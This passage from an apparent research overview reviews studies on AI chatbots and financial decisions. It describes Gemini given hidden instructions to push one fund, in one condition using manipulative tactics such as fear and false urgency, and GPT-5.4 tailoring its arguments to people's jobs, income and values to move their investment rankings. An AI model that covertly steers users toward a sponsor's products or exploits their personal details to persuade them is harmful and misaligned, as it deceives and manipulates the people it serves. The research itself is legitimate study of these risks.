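In the finance task, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read cards that favoured one fund. The other two talked for at least five turns to Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one fund. For one of these groups, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to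 fear or false urgency. For the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

Both versions of Gemini were more likely than the cards to switch people's preference from one fund to the other. The manipulative version was no better at this than the version told not to deceive, but it was better at strengthening a preference people already had. Of the three tasks, Gemini had the most influence in the finance task and the least in the health task, where people chose between invented food supplements.

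Participants could also stake a small bonus, $1 in the United States, on their final choice of funds, and those who had talked to Gemini were more likely to do so. This suggests the conversations made people more confident in their plan, but it doesn't show that the plan was worse, because neither fund was right for everyone. The main measure counted how many people switched sides, not how much money they moved, so the fund experiment gives a clearer idea of how large such effects are.

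The two experiments imply that a company could sell its own products, such as a particular fund, by instructing a chatbot to favour them and make the best honest case for them. In both experiments the researchers gave the chatbot its goal, so the results don't show that today's general-purpose chatbots favour anyone's products.

Personal information could make this kind of steering more effective. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the person preferred. When it tied its arguments to the person's job, income, household and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Matching the chatbot's tone to the person's personality made no clear difference.

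People who got the tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or more often right. A company that monitored only customer ratings would therefore miss the effect. This has mattered more in practice since June 2026, when OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save details about their finances. Zaino describes other research by So in which people were less willing to tell a financial adviser about frivolous spending than about a medical emergency, and found it easier to tell an AI about embarrassing matters. Such openness could improve the advice, but it would also give a chatbot with a stake in the user's decision more information to use in persuading them.

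### Real trades, balances and debts

There is no field evidence yet on whether talking to a chatbot leaves people with more savings, less debt or a better pension. A study would need to link chatbot use to bank, brokerage or pension records and compare users with similar non-users. People's own reports of gains and mistakes can't replace that comparison.

The closest evidence comes from the stock market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages, all in American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during the outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a separate study in which small investors' trades began to follow AI-generated sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped following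 it during outages. Some people were clearly using ChatGPT to decide when or what to trade.

It is much less clear whether they traded better. The outage study found that small investors' trades were more alike when ChatGPT was available, and that prices tended to recover after these investors sold heavily. People may have been overreacting to the same answers, but many of the estimates are only weakly distinguishable from chance. The trading data are also anonymous, so we can't tell which investors used ChatGPT or how much those investors gained or lost.

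*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) analysed 40,000 questions that investors had asked a chatbot and surveyed 2,175 investors. Nearly half of those surveyed already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. The study describes what investors ask and how they see the technology, but it doesn't measure how their investments perform.

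In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier decisions, and this left them better off financially within the experiment. The banker's involvement seems to have made the advice more emotionally appealing. The effect was not explained by customers thinking the banker improved the advice.

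These customers received finished advice instead of talking with a chatbot. That may be why the human made such a difference here, while in the fund experiment the chatbot was at least as persuasive as the professionals. A chatbot can answer objections, so it can persuade people who would ignore the same recommendation in a letter.

Researchers have registered further trials. In *Robo-Advising Meets Large Language Models*, investors on an automated investment platform learn about risk and performance from a chatbot, from articles and videos, or from a human assistant. d'Astous and Voigt (2026), in *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, plan to compare no advice, advice from a professional with or without AI, and advice directly from AI. They were still adding to the design in November 2026. Their participants will divide money among assets set up for the experiment,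 so the trial won't measure what happens to people's own accounts.
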